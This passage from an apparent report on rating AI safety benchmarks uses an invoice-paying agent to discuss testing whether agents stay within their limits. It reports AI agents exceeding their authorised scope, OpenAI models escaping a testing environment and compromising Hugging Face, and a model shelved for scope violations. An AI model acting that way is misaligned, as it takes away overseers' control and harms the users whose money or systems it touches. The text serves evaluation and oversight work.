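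Suppose instead that the scorer flags no violations on 200 independent tasks. The agent could still break its limits on up to about 1.5% of such tasks. The developer also has to allow for missed violations, since nobody has measured the scorer's error rates. If the scorer catches only 60% of violations, the upper bound rises to $1.5\%/0.6 = 2.5\%$, or 250 violations in 10,000 tasks. Real invoices probably tempt an agent less often than tasks written to tempt it, but nobody knows how much less without data from practice.

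| Result | What the chat prompts permit | What the agent test permits |
|---|---|---|
| Bad | The model helps people who ask for harm. No conclusion about scope. | Once people have confirmed the violations, the agent does exceed its scope in some situations. Delay the release. |
| Good | The model resists harmful requests of this kind in chat. No conclusion about scope. | The test found no violation in these simulations. This supports a trial with human approval, but not unsupervised use. |

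As with AgentHarm, failed attempts can look safe, so the completion rate belongs beside the violation rate as supporting evidence.

### When no candidate passes

The developer's worst option is to quote the chat score just because it is the only one with a good rating. The release report should state that no benchmark met the minimums for this risk. The developer can then proceed in several ways.

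With funding, the benchmark's missing evidence could be gathered without years of work. Reviewers need about 60 genuine violations to estimate, within 10 percentage points, the share that the scorer catches, if that share is around 80%. The invoice agent may not produce that many, but the developer can collect them by running older or less careful agents on the same tasks. An outside laboratory could also run the test, which would raise the benchmark's grade for shared use to "Limited".

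A developer can also build its own evaluation. NIST's draft *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) describes a four-stage method for doing this (TEVV stands for test, evaluation, verification and validation). An organisation starts from its objectives and puts the system through "Events" and "Tools" that produce data on "Blocks", the concepts it wants to measure. For the invoice agent, the event might be a simulated month of invoices, the tool might be a payment log, and the block might be adherence to payment limits. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) contrasts the method with "one-size-fits-all" tests. Corporate Compliance Insights warns against treating the result as a certificate, since a passing score can create the wrong kind of confidence. A new test also starts with a blank rating card, which the developer has to fill in as it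 would for any other benchmark.

Changing the decision is often the quickest solution. The developer could release a version that only proposes payments and have a person approve each one. The Princeton researchers similarly argue that an agent with 90% accuracy may be good enough to assist a person but not to act on its own.

Such a release also produces evidence. The National Law Review article describes a "near-miss" as an event that didn't become an incident but presented a foreseeable or imminent risk of one. If the agent prepares a $700 payment without asking and a manager blocks it, the company has a near-miss and no loss. Several months of near-miss records from real offices would provide the comparison with practice that the agent test lacks. If the test's scores rank several versions of the agent in the same order as their near-miss rates, the developer has a much better case for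 unsupervised use. However, managers who approve hundreds of payments a day will start to click without reading, so someone should also check a sample of the approved payments.

### What official guidance asks

NIST also puts relevance first in AI 800-2, its draft guidance on automated benchmark evaluations. It advises evaluators to define their objectives (Practice 1.1) and then select benchmarks that meet them (Practice 1.2). NIST released the initial public draft on 30 January 2026 and accepted comments until 31 March. The International Network's guide of July 2026 still cites that draft.

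The draft mainly concerns capability, though NIST notes that many of its practices also apply to other properties. The Princeton researchers want Practice 1.2 to favour benchmarks that allow repeated runs, vary the wording and conditions, and state the limits an agent must respect. They want to measure "reliability", which here means how dependably an agent behaves rather than how well measurements agree. In more than 500 benchmark runs with 14 models, they found that accuracy rose steadily between early 2024 and late 2025, but reliability improved only marginally. If that holds more widely, a high capability score is poor evidence that an agent will stay within its limits. They call their findings preliminary because they used few benchmarks.

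The July 2026 guide is the network's first best-practice document, according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). It is for third-party evaluators. They should establish why they are testing, define the construct and what it leaves out, and only then survey the public benchmarks. For each candidate they should:

- record what its developers claim to measure and how accurate the claim is, and inspect items by hand where possible;
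- check that the difficulty suits the systems under test;
- consider the number and diversity of items, and the risk of contamination;
- weigh the cost, and look for results that others have reported.

This is close to the first half of a rating card, but the guide doesn't cover tests of agents or "propensity evaluations", which measure how likely a system is to behave in a certain way. A test of whether an agent exceeds its scope falls into both categories, so the invoice agent's developer can use the guide's method but gets no specific advice, though the network notes that many of its practices also apply to agents.

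Under the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, tests of a model have to be reproducible and valid both internally and externally (Safety and Security chapter, Appendix 3, as summarised by the International Network). Internal validity means that a result reflects the model and not a fault in the test, and external validity means that the result carries over to real conditions. These requirements overlap heavily with the criteria for validation and stable scoring. They will be hard to meet for agents with public tests alone. *Bench-2-CoP* (2025), a paper on benchmarks and EU compliance, judges current benchmarks ill-equipped to assess the new risks of autonomous agents.

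None of the three documents grades benchmarks, so each evaluator has to make its own judgement. Two companies could follow the same guidance and disagree about a test, and neither would have to publish its reasons. More guidance is coming, but on other subjects. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), a draft published in November and open for comment until 22 February, covers uplift, the extra help that people get from an AI system.

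### Ratings favour risks that are easy to measure

A risk that can be tested with clear prompts and scored quickly will get validated benchmarks sooner than one that takes months to appear. If companies then rely only on highly rated benchmarks, they will monitor the risks that are easy to test and neglect the others.

Even without ratings, most safety benchmarks already test known risks. Yu and colleagues sorted 210 of them by how well people understood the risk beforehand. They found that 170 test known risks with known triggers, while 33 look for new forms of an understood risk. Five cover problems that researchers have documented elsewhere but rarely treat as safety issues, such as the effect of unfamiliar data. Only two look for entirely unforeseen behavior. According to the International Network, one cause is that automatic scoring creates pressure to choose constructs a machine can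 easily score.

Ratings could make this worse if a company starts from the list of rated benchmarks. The procedure starts from the risk instead, so a risk without a good test shows up as an empty line in the company's records. These empty lines then need to be ranked, because nobody can fill them all at once.

The Centre pour la Sécurité de l'IA (CeSIA), a French AI safety organisation, provides a starting point. It took a middling case of each risk, estimated its probability and severity, and multiplied the two. *Which AI Safety Benchmark Do We Need Most in 2025?*, a forum post, adds a score from 0 to 10 for how well existing benchmarks and methods cover the risk:

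$$\text{need} = \text{probability} \times \text{severity} \times (10 - \text{coverage})$$

Six of the published rows are below.

| Risk | Probability | Severity | Expected severity | Coverage | Need |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| News feeds that create echo chambers | 75% | 30 | 22.5 | 0 | 225 |
| Concentration of power in AI companies | 65% | 20 | 13 | 0 | 130 |
| Autonomous weapons | 80% | 20 | 16 | 3 | 112 |
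| Loss of control | 60% | 50 | 30 | 7 | 90 |
| Easier access to weapons of mass destruction | 25% | 90 | 22.5 | 8 | 45 |
| Suffering on a massive scale | 5% | 200 | 10 | 6 | 40 |

All the inputs are rough judgements, and the post describes its coverage scores as subjective. These judgements strongly affect the ranking. Loss of control, which includes systems that operate beyond the limits their creators set, has the highest expected severity in the table but only the fourth-highest need. Its coverage score is 7 out of 10 because of one set of sabotage tests from Anthropic, although the post urgently calls for more benchmarks on this risk. With a coverage score of 2, its need would be 240 and it would rank first.

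Maturity ratings could make the coverage score less arbitrary. A benchmark would count towards coverage only if it measures the risk and meets the minimum ratings for a stated decision. If the decision is whether to approve a release, the new agent test would not count until somebody validates its scorer.

The formula also lacks a factor for whether a benchmark is possible. The post lists the concentration of power as "unassessable", gives it a coverage of 0 and so ranks it second. It proposes counting how many companies make the best models, which is a useful statistic but not a test of an AI system. A reader of the post objected that AI systems that can speed up AI research would make every other risk worse. The reply was to raise each risk's probability accordingly. This would change the ranking only if faster research affected some risks more than others, because raising every probability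 by the same factor would leave the order the same.

### Developers will optimise for whatever gets rated

Once buyers know which benchmark to rely on first, AI developers have a strong reason to train for it. *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* notes that developers can often reach a benchmark's targets through sustained optimisation. Sometimes the training data includes material from the benchmark itself. *Bench-2-CoP* cites OpenAI's confirmation that it trained GPT-4 on data from two mathematics benchmarks, GSM8K and MATH.

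Some optimisation for a benchmark is welcome. If a developer trains its agent to respect written permissions because a benchmark tests for that, the benchmark has served its purpose. Optimisation becomes a problem when the score improves more than the behaviour. A steward can detect this with fresh, hidden tasks, as it would detect leaked items. If an agent's violation rate falls from 12% to 2% on the public tasks but only from 12% to 9% on the hidden ones, most of the improvement is specific to the public tasks.

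Some recent government tests, such as DualChem, use unseen data from the start. DualChem's developer, Scale AI, told FedScoop that governments need their own tests. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* describes a NIST programme that tests models on blind data, starting with large models that handle images and text.

Benchmark developers may also optimise for the rating itself. Publishing a change log and naming a contact person takes almost no effort. Recruiting independent laboratories or paying people to label thousands of answers is expensive, and the results are much harder to fake. A rater who suspects gaming should first check the card's entries on independent laboratories and human labelling.

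### New dangers arrive before mature tests

A benchmark needs a definition, tasks, a validated scorer, outside users and some comparison with what happens in practice. Putting these in place usually takes more than a year, but a new model can introduce a new danger on the day it is released. The agencies published their definition of a control incident only after OpenAI's models had escaped a testing environment and compromised the Hugging Face platform.

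A rule that allowed only mature benchmarks would leave developers with nothing to use until benchmarks matured. The minimum maturity is lower for stopping a system than for approving one, which is meant to prevent this. A week-old test can justify a delay if people confirm the failures it finds, since a false alarm then mostly means time lost reading transcripts. Approval has to wait for better evidence or come with tighter limits on the system. Companies will dislike having to slow down for new dangers, but the alternative is to treat a missing test as a good result.

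None of this helps with a danger that nobody has thought of, because there is no construct to rate. Finding such dangers requires open-ended searches. Yu and colleagues describe researchers who had language models write new tests, and others who let many agents interact and found that they began to behave like a herd. Researchers can then use the findings to define what new benchmarks should measure.

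### Internal tests may be more useful than public ones

The best recent evidence for this objection is OpenAI's decision on GPT-6.1 Astra. Reuters (2026) reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* that the company shelved the model's planned October release after internal tests in which the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope. The risk is the same as for the invoice agent, and the result changed a commercially important decision.

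It also fits the interviews for *Between Rigor and Reality*, in which industry developers said they relied on internal tests to make decisions. One saw no clear consequence of a good or bad score on a published safety benchmark, beyond letting a company say its product is okay. He thought companies often promoted such benchmarks for publicity.

Internal tests have advantages. A company can build them around its own product and change them within days. If it is careful, it can also keep them out of its training data.

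But the Astra case is mainly evidence about decisions not to release a model. OpenAI had a strong commercial reason to release this one, so its decision not to is credible even to people who know nothing about the tests. Outsiders would have much less reason to trust an approval based on the same tests, because it would suit the company's interests. The public is also far more likely to hear about a release that internal tests prevented than about a fault they missed. One shelved model therefore doesn't show how often such tests let an unsafe model through.

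The choice between internal and public tests depends on who is deciding. The company can use an internal test as its primary probe if the test meets the minimums, and the rating card doesn't require a test to be public. A buyer or regulator needs evidence from outside the company. One interviewee valued safety benchmarks because they could be used to hold developers accountable, independently of the developers' own work on their models.

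An internal test can serve both if an outside auditor checks it on the terms suggested earlier for hidden items. Until then, a buyer of the invoice agent should treat good internal results from the developer as supporting evidence and bad ones as a reason not to buy.
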